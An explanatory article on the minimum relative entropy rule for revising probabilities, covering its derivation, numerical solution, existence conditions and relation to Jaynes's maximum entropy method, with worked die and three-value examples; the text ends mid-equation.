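# Revising beliefs by minimum relative entropy, and how the rule relates to maximum entropy

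## What problem does the rule solve, and what does it say?

The minimum relative entropy rule (MRE) is a method for revising a probability distribution when new information puts a condition on the revised distribution, most often that some quantity must have a stated expected value. Many distributions usually meet such a condition. The rule is to adopt the one closest to the previous distribution, as measured by relative entropy, a quantity from information theory. Statisticians, physicists, engineers and philosophers have worked on the rule since the late 1950s, often under different names. It is closely related to Bayesian conditioning, the standard way to revise probabilities on learning that something is true, and to the maximum entropy method (MaxEnt) of the physicist Edwin Jaynes, a way to assign probabilities in the first place.

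### A die with an expected score of 4.5

A player is about to toss a six-sided die and gives each face a probability of 1/6. Her expected score, the average of the six scores weighted by their probabilities, is 3.5. Before the toss, she learns from a source she fully trusts that the expected score for this die is 4.5. Her probabilities are now inconsistent with what she knows, so she has to change them.

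The distribution she held before the news is the prior, q. The distribution she adopts afterwards is the posterior, p. The news itself is a moment constraint, a requirement that the posterior give some quantity f a stated expected value F:

E[f] = Σ p(x) f(x) = F

Here f(x) is the score x, and F is 4.5. If f instead equals 1 on the outcomes in some set A and 0 elsewhere, its expected value is the probability of A, so "A has probability 0.7" is also a moment constraint.

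The constraint does not determine the player's posterior, because she has six probabilities to choose and only two equations to satisfy, one for the sum and one for the mean. She could put half her probability on face 4 and half on face 5. She could rule out faces 1 and 2 and treat the other four as equally likely. Or she could let the probabilities rise linearly from .024 for face 1 to .310 for face 6. All three distributions have a mean of 4.5 and satisfy the axioms of probability, so she needs a further rule to choose one.

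The example comes from lectures that Jaynes gave at Brandeis University in 1962. In the original, as presented in Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables*, someone has tossed the die N times and reports only that the average was 4.5, and the question is what probability to give each face on the next toss. The player above is instead told the expected value directly, which avoids having to argue from the average of a sample to the expected value of a distribution.

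### Why conditioning does not directly apply

Bayesian conditioning is the obvious candidate for the further rule. When one learns that an event E (a set of outcomes) is true, one replaces the probability of every event A with its probability given E, P(A and E)/P(E). If the player learns that the score will be even, she drops the odd faces, keeps 2, 4 and 6, and rescales their probabilities to 1/3 each.

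"The expected score is 4.5" describes the probability distribution over the die's faces, not the outcome of a roll. The player can tell from the face on top whether the score was even, but not whether the expected score was 4.5. Because the statement does not correspond to a set of faces, the player's prior does not assign it a probability, and the ratio that defines conditioning is undefined.

She could condition on an ordinary event that happens to produce the right mean, such as "the score is at least 3", which leaves probability 1/4 on each of faces 3 to 6. But she would then be certain that faces 1 and 2 cannot come up, which nobody told her. Alternatively, she could enlarge the space of possibilities to include hypotheses about which distribution is correct, and assign higher-order probabilities to those hypotheses. She could then condition on the information about the mean, but she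 would need many more prior probabilities than the six she started with.

The player has received what Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, called testable information. A piece of information is testable if, for any proposed distribution, there is a procedure that determines unambiguously whether the distribution agrees with it. "The parameter is less than 6" and "there is at least a 90 percent probability that the parameter exceeds 10" are both testable. Jaynes's example of untestable information is a report that someone named Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the parameter might be greater than 100. The report may well be relevant, particularly to someone who respects Jones's judgement, but no one can check a distribution against it.

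The physicist Ariel Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, goes further and defines information as constraints of this sort, meaning whatever restricts the distributions a rational person may hold. On this account, a constraint has its effect if the person accepts it as true, even if it is false, though Caticha adds that accepting constraints indiscriminately would not be rational. The person must therefore decide whether to trust the source of the 4.5 before applying any updating rule, and the rule cannot help with that decision.

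### The maximum entropy answer

Jaynes's own answer uses Shannon entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in his mathematical theory of communication:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It equals 0 when one outcome has probability 1, and it is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. For a die, the greatest value is ln 6, or about 1.792.

In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the greatest Shannon entropy among those that fit the available information. He described this distribution as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". The idea is that a less spread-out distribution would favour some outcomes more than the information justifies. He first applied the principle to physics, showing that the usual computational rules of statistical mechanics follow from it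 without any separate physical argument.

For a die with mean 4.5, MaxEnt gives faces 1 to 6 the probabilities

.054, .079, .114, .165, .240, .347

In the MaxEnt distribution, each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the one before it, and the entropy is 1.614. A straight-line distribution, in which the probabilities rise by equal steps, looks just as free of unwarranted assumptions, and it also gives every face a positive probability. Its entropy is only slightly lower, at 1.595, but it makes face 1 less than half as probable as MaxEnt does. Anyone who prefers the MaxEnt distribution therefore needs a reason to think that entropy is the right quantity to maximise.

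Jaynes's 1968 paper uses a physical example to show where he meant the method to fit. An impurity atom can sit at any of n evenly spaced sites in a one-dimensional crystal. X-ray experiments have shown that cos(kx), where x is the position of the site, averaged 0.3 over many previous instances. MaxEnt gives each site a probability proportional to exp(0.63 cos(kx)), which mildly favors sites where cos(kx) is larger. Jaynes supposed that a neutron fired at the crystal reflects with a probability that depends on sin²(kx). The expected value of sin²(kx) is 0.48, compared with 0.50 if all sites were equally likely. If the average of cos(kx) had been 0.95 instead of 0.3, the expected value would have been 0.09. Once the neutron experiment has produced its counts, Jaynes uses Bayes's theorem to update on them, with the MaxEnt distribution as the prior.

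This scheme uses the average first, to set a prior, and the data second. That order suited Jaynes, who wanted priors that any two people with the same information would have to agree on. Someone who already has a distribution, perhaps built up from years of evidence, and then learns an expected value has a different problem. She wants to keep as much of her distribution as the new constraint allows, but the formula for Shannon entropy has no term for her earlier beliefs.

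### Relative entropy and the rule

Relative entropy supplies that place:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]

The relative entropy of the new distribution p with respect to the prior q is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the factor by which each outcome's probability has changed. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if p gives any probability to an outcome that q ruled out, so a revision that keeps it finite leaves every outcome with zero prior probability at zero.

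Relative entropy also has a statistical interpretation. Suppose p is correct, and an observer uses repeated tosses to judge whether p or q is correct. On average, each toss raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of p by D(p‖q), so a small relative entropy means that the two distributions are hard to tell apart.

Relative entropy is not a distance in the everyday sense, because it depends on the order of its arguments. Between the MaxEnt distribution for the die and the uniform one it is 0.178 in one direction and 0.193 in the other. MRE uses the direction with the posterior first:

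*Among all distributions p that meet the constraint E[f] = F, adopt the one for which D(p‖q) is least.*

The solution multiplies each prior probability by exp(λf) and rescales the results to sum to one, with λ chosen so that the constraint holds. For the player with the fair-die prior, D(p‖q) equals ln 6 − H(p), so minimizing relative entropy maximizes Shannon entropy, and MRE gives her the same six probabilities as MaxEnt. With an uneven prior, the two methods generally give different answers.

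| Distribution with mean 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | H(p) | D(p‖q), q uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half each on faces 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .500 | .500 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.099 |
| Equal on faces 3 to 6 | 0 | 0 | .250 | .250 | .250 | .250 | 1.386 | 0.405 |
| Straight line | .024 | .081 | .138 | .195 | .252 | .310 | 1.595 | 0.196 |
| MRE and MaxEnt | .054 | .079 | .114 | .165 | .240 | .347 | 1.614 | 0.178 |

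If the player had learned that the expected score is 3.5, which her prior already implied, the closest distribution would have been the prior itself and she would have changed nothing. Caticha bases the method on this conservatism. Under what he calls the principle of minimal updating, one changes beliefs only as far as the new information requires, because past learning is valuable. He compares the principle to inertia in mechanics. The principle alone does not settle how to measure the size of a change, and the straight-line distribution would be the smaller change on some other measures of closeness.

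### Names and signs

The literature has several names for this one rule, and two of them sound like opposites. Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, call it the method of maximum relative entropy. They define relative entropy with a minus sign in front, and with an integral in place of the sum so as to cover continuous quantities:

S[p,q] = −∫ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)] dx

This is −D(p‖q). Its maximum is zero, at p = q, and maximising it is the same as minimising D. The sign follows from their setup, which they take from the physicist John Skilling. One ranks all the candidate posteriors by preference, gives better candidates higher numbers, and picks the top one. On that scale the MRE distribution for the die scores −0.178 and the straight line −0.196.

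A reader who mixed up the two conventions and took "maximum relative entropy" as an instruction to maximise D would choose the distribution furthest from the prior. For the die, that distribution puts 7/8 of the probability on face 5 and 1/8 on face 1.

The statistician Solomon Kullback called the rule "minimum discrimination information", which fits the statistical reading above, that the new distribution should be as hard as possible to discriminate from the old. "Minimum cross-entropy" is common in engineering. In that name "cross-entropy" means D(p‖q), but many authors now use the term for −Σ p(x) ln q(x), which equals H(p) + D(p‖q). Minimising that quantity over p is a different problem. With a uniform prior on the die, it equals ln 6 for every candidate distribution, so minimising it would not single one out. Philosophers also use "infomin", short for minimising information, where the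 information is again D(p‖q).

Caticha has since dropped the word "relative" and calls the method maximum entropy, or ME, arguing that every entropy is relative to some prior, even when the prior is uniform and unstated. He reserves "MaxEnt" for Jaynes's method. Not every author makes this distinction, so a paper with "maximum entropy" in its title may be about either method.

### Where the rule came from

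Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced relative entropy into statistics in 1951. The rule appears in Kullback's 1959 book *Information Theory and Statistics*, and *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning* (2011) cites page 37 of Kullback's work as its first statement. Good's *Maximum Entropy for Hypothesis Formulation, Especially for Multidimensional Contingency Tables* (1963) applied maximum entropy and some generalisations of it to tables that count people or things by several categories at once. In 1980 the philosopher P. M. Williams derived Bayesian conditioning as a special case of the rule, and Caticha and Giffin credit him with doing so first. In the same year John Shore and Rodney Johnson published an axiomatic argument for the rule. Caticha credits them with realising that the updating method itself could be given axioms without first agreeing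 on what a measure of information should be, though he notes that their axioms drew criticism. His paper with Giffin revised the axioms in reply to some of the critics.

Caticha describes the method as a direct descendant of Jaynes's MaxEnt and not of Kullback's statistics. Jaynes cited both Kullback's book and Good's paper in 1968 to support maximum entropy, but the two traditions interpreted the rule's output differently. Good saw maximum entropy as a heuristic for generating null hypotheses, which a statistician would then test against data. In *The Information in Contingency Tables*, Kullback (1974) used the rule to estimate the entries of a table under an outside hypothesis while preserving the features of the observed data that the hypothesis did not constrain. He also treated the fit as something to test. Jaynes and Caticha make the much stronger claim that the resulting distribution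 is what a rational person ought to believe given the available information, and most of the philosophical dispute about the rule concerns this claim.

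## How is the posterior computed, and what fixes the multiplier and the normalising constant?

The posterior minimises relative entropy subject to the conditions that the probabilities sum to one and that f has expected value F. The standard method is to use Lagrange multipliers. One subtracts each condition from the relative entropy, weighted by an unknown number (its multiplier), finds where the derivatives are zero, and then chooses the multipliers so that the conditions hold.

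### Deriving the exponential form

Take a finite set of outcomes, each with positive prior probability. Let α be the multiplier for the sum and λ the multiplier for the expected value. The function to work with, the Lagrangian, is

L = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)] − α[Σ p(x) − 1] − λ[Σ p(x) f(x) − F]

The unknowns are the probabilities p(x), one for each outcome. The derivative of L with respect to any one of them is

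∂L/∂p(x) = ln[p(x)/q(x)] + 1 − α − λf(x)

Setting this to zero and solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = q(x) exp(α − 1) exp(λf(x))

The factor exp(α − 1) is the same for every outcome, and the probabilities sum to one only if

exp(1 − α) = Σ q(x) exp(λf(x)) = Z(λ)

So α equals 1 − ln Z(λ), and the posterior is

p(x) = q(x) exp(λf(x)) / Z(λ)

The normalising constant Z absorbs the multiplier α, leaving only λ to find. Vanslette (2017) makes the same substitution in *The Quantum Bayes Rule and Generalizations from the Quantum Maximum Entropy Method*. Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, call exp(λf)/Z a "canonical" factor, a term from statistical mechanics. Physicists often write the exponent with a minus sign, which reverses the sign of λ and changes nothing else.

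The second derivative of L with respect to p(x) is 1/p(x), which is positive, and the mixed derivatives are zero, so the stationary point is a minimum. The derivation needs no separate condition that probabilities be non-negative, because an exponential is always positive.

The posterior odds of outcome x against outcome y are the prior odds, q(x)/q(y), multiplied by exp(λ[f(x) − f(y)]). Two outcomes with the same value of f keep their prior odds, whatever λ is. For the die with mean 4.5, λ is about 0.371, so the factor between neighbouring faces is exp(0.371), or about 1.45.

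### The equation for λ

Differentiating ln Z shows how to find λ:

d ln Z/dλ = Σ q(x) f(x) exp(λf(x)) / Z(λ) = Σ p(x) f(x)

The right-hand side is the expected value of f under the distribution with that λ. The constraint therefore becomes a single equation in a single unknown:

d ln Z/dλ = F

Differentiating again gives E[f²] − (E[f])², the variance of f under the same distribution. The variance is positive unless f has the same value on every outcome, so the expected value of f increases with λ and equals F for at most one λ. At λ = 0 the expected value is the prior mean. As λ goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on the outcomes where f is largest, and as λ goes to minus infinity, on those where f is smallest. Every F strictly between the smallest and largest values of f therefore has exactly one λ, which is positive if F is above the prior mean and negative if F is below it.

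The value of λ depends on the units of f. If f is a length, measuring it in centimetres instead of metres makes f a hundred times larger and λ a hundred times smaller, but the posterior stays the same. Adding a constant to both f and F changes Z but not λ. So neither λ nor Z alone measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior.

### An example with three values

Let a quantity take the values 1, 2 and 3 with prior probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Its prior mean is 5/3, and the new information is that the mean is 2. With t = exp(λ), the unnormalised posterior weights are t/2, t²/3 and t³/6.

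A small rearrangement makes the equation for λ easier to solve. The mean equals F exactly when the weighted deviations from F cancel, that is, when Σ q(x)[f(x) − F] exp(λf(x)) = 0, and Z drops out. Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, use the equation in this form for a method they call entropic tilting, which is the forecasters' name for MRE. Here the deviations are −1, 0 and 1, so

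−t/2 + t³/6 = 0

This gives t² = 3, so t = √3 and λ = ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.549. The weights are √3/2, 1 and √3/2, and their sum is Z = 1 + √3 ≈ 2.732. Dividing by Z gives the posterior

p ≈ (.317, .366, .317)

The posterior mean is .317 + .732 + .951 = 2.000. The prior odds of the value 3 against the value 1 were one to three, and the factor exp(2λ) = 3 makes them even. The probability of the middle value also rises slightly, from .333 to .366.

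### Solving for λ numerically

Most problems have no such closed solution, so one finds λ by successive approximation. Newton's method replaces the curve of E[f] against λ with its tangent at the current guess, and moves to the point where the tangent reaches F. The slope of the curve is the variance, so each step is

new λ = λ + (F − E[f]) / Var(f)

with the mean and variance taken under the distribution for the current λ. Starting from λ = 0 means starting from the prior. In the example, the prior variance is 5/9 and the mean has to rise by 1/3, so the first step goes to (1/3)/(5/9) = 0.6. That is slightly too far, and the second step corrects it.

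| Newton step | λ | Z | Mean of f | Variance of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1.6667 | 0.5556 |
| First | 0.6000 | 3.0260 | 2.0321 | 0.6332 |
| Second | 0.5493 | 2.7318 | 2.0000 | 0.6340 |

The first step alone gives a useful estimate of λ. Tallman and West show that, for a small change in the mean, λ is approximately the change divided by the prior variance.

Newton's method can also fail badly. Suppose the prior is (.98, .01, .01) and the required mean is again 2. The correct λ is ln √98, or about 2.29. The prior variance is only 0.049, so the first step from zero goes to about 19.8, where nearly all the probability is on the value 3 and the variance is about three billionths. The second step then lands near minus 380 million. The remedy is to treat the problem as a minimisation. Dey and Juneja (2012), in *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence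 measures*, point out that solving for the multipliers is equivalent to finding the lowest point of a convex function. For one constraint, the function is

ln Z(λ) − λF

Its derivative is E[f] − F, which is zero at the right λ, and its second derivative is the variance of f. A program can check whether each Newton step lowers this function and, if not, halve the step until it does.

λ can be calculated exactly when the constraint fixes the probability of an event. Then f is 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere, and λ is the change in the event's log odds. For example, raising a probability from .4 to .7 requires λ = ln(.7/.3) − ln(.4/.6) ≈ 1.253. Tallman and West derive the corresponding formula for several mutually exclusive events, which lets a forecaster fix the quartiles of a distribution without a numerical search.

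If the prior is too complicated for sums or integrals, one can approximate the posterior by drawing a large random sample from the prior and weighting each draw in proportion to exp(λf). The weights also indicate how far the constraint moves the posterior from the prior. If a few draws carry most of the weight, the effective sample size, 1/Σw² for weights w that sum to one, is much smaller than the number of draws. Tallman and West tried this on the sum of two positively dependent lognormal quantities. When they raised its quartiles by 5, 15 and 20 percent, the effective sample size was around 70 percent of the number of draws. When they raised them by 15, 25 and 50 percent, it was around 17 percent.

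### Why the solution is the global minimum

The derivation above found a stationary point by calculus. A short algebraic argument proves more, that no other distribution that meets the constraint is as close to the prior. Let r be any distribution with E[f] = F. Splitting the logarithm gives

D(r‖q) = Σ r ln(r/p) + Σ r ln(p/q)

The first sum is D(r‖p). In the second, ln(p/q) equals λf − ln Z, and because r gives f the expected value F, its average under r is λF − ln Z. Its average under p is the same number, since p also meets the constraint, and that average is by definition D(p‖q). Therefore

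D(r‖q) = D(r‖p) + D(p‖q)

D(r‖p) is positive unless r = p, so every other distribution that meets the constraint is further from q than p is. Tallman and West call this the "really insightful proof". It also works for continuous quantities, with integrals in place of sums.

In the three-value example, the distributions with mean 2 are those that give 1 and 3 equal probability, and the identity is easy to check on a few of them.

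| r | D(r‖p) | D(p‖q) | D(r‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1.005 | 0.094 | 1.099 |
| (.25, .50, .25) | 0.037 | 0.094 | 0.131 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.002 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| (.40, .20, .40) | 0.065 | 0.094 | 0.159 |

Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, compares the identity to Pythagoras' theorem, with relative entropy in place of squared distance. In this analogy, the posterior is the foot of a perpendicular from the prior to the set of distributions that meet the constraint. Csiszar calls it the I-projection of the prior. The identity holds for any finite number of moment constraints, but Csiszar constructs a case with infinitely many constraints in which the left side can exceed the right.

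Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the same result from a more general identity, which compares two arbitrary values of λ and needs no derivatives. The identity also implies a result in the reverse direction to the MRE problem, that for every distribution r with mean F, p minimises D(r‖·) among all distributions of the form q exp(λf)/Z.

### The minimum value and the meaning of λ

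The proof also supplies the size of the revision:

D(p‖q) = λF − ln Z(λ)

In the example, this is 2 × 0.5493 − 1.0051 = 0.0936. Such numbers are average shifts in log odds, and Tallman and West suggest converting them into probabilities. For someone who starts with even odds between p and q, a shift of 0.0936 in favour of p raises the probability of p to about 52.3 percent.

Trying the wrong λ in the same formula always gives too small a number. Dymetman's identity implies that, for any λ and any r that meets the constraint,

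D(r‖q) ≥ λF − ln Z(λ)

So the minimum relative entropy is also the maximum of λF − ln Z(λ) over all λ, a relation called Legendre duality. This makes it possible to bound the minimum without solving for λ. At λ = 0.6, the value after the first Newton step, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.0927. The uniform distribution has the right mean, so its relative entropy of 0.0959 is an upper bound.

The multiplier λ is also the rate at which the minimum relative entropy changes with F. When the required mean is 2, λ is 0.549, and raising the mean to 2.01 increases the relative entropy by about 0.0056, close to 0.01 times 0.549. λ rises with F at a rate of one over the variance, so above the prior mean, each further increase of the same size in F adds more relative entropy than the last. The minimum relative entropy is therefore a convex function of F, with its lowest value, zero, at the prior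 mean.

### Continuous quantities

For a continuous quantity, q and p are densities and Z is an integral, but the formulas are otherwise the same. Suppose the prior is normal with mean μ and variance σ², and the only new information is that the mean is F. The posterior density is proportional to

exp[−(x − μ)²/(2σ²) + λx]

Completing the square turns this into a constant times exp[−(x − μ − λσ²)²/(2σ²)], which is a normal density with mean μ + λσ² and variance σ². The constraint then gives

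λ = (F − μ)/σ²

If the prior is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the posterior is normal with the new mean F and the same standard deviation. The normalising constant is Z = exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2), and the relative entropy is (F − μ)²/(2σ²). For a prior with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, a new mean of 106 gives λ = 6/225 ≈ 0.027 and a relative entropy of 0.08. Because ln Z is quadratic in λ, Newton's method finds λ in one step.

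The rule preserves the variance when the prior is normal, but not in general. Tallman and West also consider a Poisson prior with mean μ, the Poisson being the usual distribution for counts of rare events. The posterior is again Poisson, with mean F and λ = ln(F/μ). A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so the variance changes from μ to F, although the new information was only about the mean.

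### Several constraints

With k constraints, E[f₁] = F₁ up to E[fₖ] = Fₖ, the Lagrangian has a multiplier for each, and the posterior is

p(x) = q(x) exp[λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₖfₖ(x)] / Z(λ₁, …, λₖ)

The derivative of ln Z with respect to each λᵢ must equal Fᵢ, which gives k equations in k unknowns. The second derivatives of ln Z form the covariance matrix of the f's under p. In Newton's method this matrix replaces the variance, and each step multiplies the vector of remaining gaps, F − E[f], by the inverse of the matrix.

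Dey and Juneja's condition for unique multipliers is that no linear combination of the f's has zero variance, except the one with all coefficients zero. For example, the constraint E[2f] = 2F repeats E[f] = F. If both are imposed, the posterior is still unique, but infinitely many pairs of multipliers produce it, and the covariance matrix has no inverse.

The multipliers also interact. Tallman and West consider two normal quantities with prior means of zero, variances of one and correlation ρ. The multiplier for the first is

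λ₁ = (F₁ − ρF₂)/(1 − ρ²)

and the formula for the second swaps the subscripts. With ρ = 0.8, F₁ = 0.5 and F₂ = 1, this gives λ₁ ≈ −0.83 and λ₂ ≈ 1.67. The first multiplier is negative even though the first mean has to rise. The reason is the correlation: moving the second mean to 1 would by itself carry the first to 0.8, and the negative multiplier pulls it back to 0.5.

One can minimise relative entropy subject to each constraint in turn, cycling through the list repeatedly, instead of solving for all the multipliers together. Csiszar proves that, for finitely many outcomes, this procedure converges to the joint solution, provided some distribution meets all the constraints and gives zero probability to every outcome the prior rules out. Statisticians have adjusted tables this way since Deming and Stephan's work of 1940. Suppose a two-by-two table has prior probabilities .4 and .1 in the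 first row and .2 and .3 in the second, and every row and column must sum to .5. Rescaling the columns and then the rows gives .364 and .136 in the first row and .154 and .346 in the second. The columns no longer sum to exactly .5, so one repeats the process until the table settles at .355 and .145 in the first row and .145 and .355 in the second.

### Inequality constraints

Sometimes the information is only a bound, such as "the mean is at least 2". If the prior already satisfies the bound, the posterior equals the prior and λ = 0. Otherwise, the closest distribution has a mean of exactly 2, because the relative entropy needed rises as the mean moves away from the prior's. The three-value posterior is therefore also the answer to "at least 2". In both cases, either the multiplier or the gap between E[f] and the bound is zero. Dey and Juneja give the full conditions for several lower bounds: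 the posterior has the usual exponential form, every multiplier attached to a lower bound is zero or positive, and any bound that the posterior exceeds has a multiplier of zero.

The sign condition matters with more than one bound. When a single lower bound is above the prior mean, the closest distribution meets it exactly. Tallman and West state that this also holds for several such bounds, but it does not always, as their own pair of correlated normals shows. With bounds of 0.5 and 1 and ρ = 0.8, meeting both exactly requires the negative multiplier above and gives a relative entropy of 0.625. Raising the first mean to 0.8 still satisfies both bounds, sets λ₁ to zero and lowers the relative entropy to 0.5. Anyone who computes the exact solution for several bounds should therefore check the signs of the multipliers before accepting it.

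### When there is no unique solution

The philosopher P. M. Williams listed four ways in which a set of constraints can fail to give a unique posterior.

If the constraints are inconsistent, there is no posterior. For example, no distribution on the faces of a die has a mean of 7. Only one distribution has a mean of exactly 6, and it puts all the probability on face 6. That distribution is the posterior, but no finite λ produces it, so a program searching for λ will keep increasing it indefinitely. Csiszar notes that a minimum typically still exists at such boundary values, with zero probability on some outcomes that the prior allowed.

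The constraints may also require positive probability where the prior has none. If the prior on the values 1, 2 and 3 is (1/2, 1/2, 0), a mean of 2.5 requires some probability on 3. Every distribution that meets the constraint then has infinite relative entropy with respect to the prior, so the rule cannot rank them. Vanslette thinks that if someone comes to believe the excluded outcome is possible, they are in a new situation and need a new prior. His example is a particle in a box whose walls have moved outwards.

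A third kind of failure arises when the set of permitted distributions is not closed, meaning that a sequence of permitted distributions can converge to one that is not permitted. "The mean is strictly greater than 2" is such a constraint. Distributions with means of 2.1, 2.01 and 2.001 come steadily closer to the prior, but they converge to a distribution with a mean of exactly 2, which the constraint excludes, so no permitted distribution is the closest to the prior.

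Finally, the set of permitted distributions may not be convex, which means that a mixture of two of them may not be permitted. For example, suppose the prior is uniform on 1, 2 and 3, and the mean must be either 1.5 or 2.5. The best distribution for the first mean is about (.616, .268, .116), and the best for the second is its mirror image. Both have a relative entropy of 0.197, so the rule does not choose between them. Their average is not permitted, because its mean is 2. Such a tie cannot occur in a convex set, because the average of the two tied distributions would also be permitted and would be closer to the prior than either.

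Csiszar's existence theorem gives conditions that rule out all four failures. If the set of permitted distributions is convex and closed, and at least one member has finite relative entropy to the prior, then exactly one member has the least relative entropy to the prior. Closed here means that the set contains every distribution its members approach, as measured by the total absolute difference of probabilities. Equality constraints on expected values always define a convex set, and with finitely many outcomes the set is also closed. For a die or a table of counts, then, the update can fail only if the constraints are inconsistent or the prior gives some outcomes zero probability.

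When the constrained quantity is unbounded, the equation for λ may have no solution, because a tiny probability far out in the tail can have a large effect on the mean. Dey and Juneja illustrate the problem with a Pareto prior, a distribution common in finance and insurance whose tail falls off only as a power of x. One version has density 2/(1 + x)³ for x ≥ 0 and a mean of 1. Suppose the required mean is 2. Raising the mean takes a positive λ, but exp(λx) grows faster than any power of x, so the integral for Z diverges for every positive λ. A negative λ keeps Z finite but lowers the mean, so no λ satisfies the equation.

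No closest distribution exists in this case, so the problem is not only with the formula. For any large number M, one can keep the prior with weight 1 − ε and give the remaining weight ε to the part of the prior above M. The mean of that part is 2M + 1, so ε = 1/(2M) brings the overall mean to 2. The relative entropy to the prior is then at most ln(1 + M)/M. For M = 1,000, ε is 0.0005 and the relative entropy is below 0.007. For M = 1,000,000, the relative entropy is below 0.000014. It can be made as small as one likes but never zero, because only the prior has zero relative entropy to itself, and its mean is 1. *The Information Projection in Moment Inequality Models* describes a broader notion of solution, from later work by Csiszar, that need not satisfy the constraints. In the Pareto case, distributions whose relative entropy approaches zero converge to the prior, which has the wrong mean.

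Csiszar's condition for unbounded quantities is that the set of λ for which Z is finite is open, meaning that it contains none of its endpoints. When the condition holds, a solution exists for every F in the interior of the possible range. It holds for a normal prior with f(x) = x, because Z is finite for every λ. For the Pareto prior, Z is finite only for λ ≤ 0. That set contains its endpoint at zero, so the condition fails and a solution is not guaranteed for every such F.

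Tallman and West recommend using a bounded f where the application allows it, since Z is then always finite. A forecaster with a heavy-tailed prior could constrain the median or the quartiles instead of the mean. Dey and Juneja keep the constraint on the mean but replace relative entropy with another measure of closeness. This can give a solution for heavy-tailed priors, but it is a different rule.

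## Where does the rule agree with Jaynes's maximum entropy method, and where does it depart from it?

MaxEnt and MRE give the same distribution whenever the prior is uniform. Write u for the distribution that gives each of n outcomes the probability 1/n. Relative entropy to u is then

D(p‖u) = Σ p(x) ln[n p(x)] = ln n + Σ p(x) ln p(x) = ln n − H(p)

The term ln n is the same for every p, so the distribution with the least relative entropy to u is the one with the greatest Shannon entropy. The proof does not depend on the form of the constraint, so the two methods also agree for bounds, for several expected values at once, and for any other condition on p.

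The two methods can also agree for a non-uniform prior, if the prior is itself an exponential in the constrained quantity. Suppose a player has used MaxEnt to set her probabilities for a die with mean 4.5, and then learns that the mean is really 4. Her prior is proportional to exp(0.371x), where x is the score, and MRE multiplies it by another exponential in x. The result is the only distribution with mean 4 that is exponential in x, so it is also the one MaxEnt gives directly for that mean. If the prior does not have this form, the two methods disagree for every mean strictly between the lowest and highest scores.

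### Priors that are not uniform

In the three-value problem, MRE changed the prior from (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) to (.317, .366, .317) to meet the new mean of 2. MaxEnt gives 1/3 to each value, because the uniform distribution has a mean of 2 and the greatest entropy of any distribution over the three values.

The gap between the two answers is small here, but it can be large. With the prior (.98, .01, .01) and the same required mean, MRE gives (.476, .048, .476), while MaxEnt still gives 1/3 to each value. They differ because MRE keeps what the prior implies about the middle value relative to its neighbours. For three equally spaced values, the ratio p(2)²/[p(1)p(3)] is the same in the MRE posterior as in the prior, because the exponential factors cancel. This ratio is 4/3 for the milder prior and about 0.01 for the extreme one, while MaxEnt always makes it 1. MaxEnt would therefore discard good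 evidence that the value 2 is rare compared with its neighbours, even though the news about the mean did not contradict it.

A defender of MaxEnt can reply that the outcomes need a finer description. Williams remarked that a finer outcome space with equal cells can often hide the need for a prior. Suppose the three values are labels on six balls in an urn, with three balls marked 1, two marked 2 and one marked 3. Treating the balls as equally likely gives the labels probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Applying MaxEnt to the six balls, with a mean label of 2, gives each ball marked 1 a probability of .106, each ball marked 2 a probability of .183 and the ball marked 3 a probability of .317. Adding the probabilities of balls with the same label gives (.317, .366, .317), which is the MRE answer.

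The same holds in general. If n(x) of the N equal cells have the value x, MaxEnt over the cells gives x a probability proportional to n(x) exp(λf(x)), and MRE gives the same result from the prior n(x)/N. Equal cells can represent any prior with rational probabilities exactly, and can approximate other priors as closely as one likes.

In physics the cells often have an independent meaning. A microstate is a complete description of the state of every particle in a system. In *Relative Entropy and Inductive Inference*, Caticha (2003) describes equal prior probabilities for microstates as the basis of statistical mechanics. A range of energies that contains more microstates then has a higher prior probability. But a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 1/6 need not have six equally likely kinds of day in mind. For her, the cells would only be another way of writing down the prior.

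Caticha concludes that anyone who uses Shannon's formula implicitly assumes equal prior probabilities for the outcomes. He finds this assumption in Shannon's axioms, which make entropy a function of the probabilities alone and give the uniform distribution a special role.

### Splitting the outcomes of a die

If the number of cells works as a hidden prior, changing the number of cells should change the MaxEnt answer. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld gave an example with a die whose expected score is 55/14, or about 3.93. One can apply MaxEnt to the six faces or to 14 finer outcomes made by splitting the faces. The information about the score is the same in both cases.

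| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt over the six faces | .111 | .129 | .150 | .174 | .202 | .234 |
| Number of cells after the split | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| MaxEnt over the 14 cells, added up by face | .071 | .143 | .214 | .143 | .214 | .214 |

A uniform distribution over the 14 cells already has the required mean score of 55/14, so MaxEnt leaves all the cells equally likely. Each face then gets a probability proportional to its number of cells. This makes face 3 more probable than face 4, though it was less probable without the split.

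The chain rule for entropy explains the change. Let c be the cell within a face. The entropy of the face and the cell together is

H(x, c) = H(x) + Σ p(x) H(c given x)

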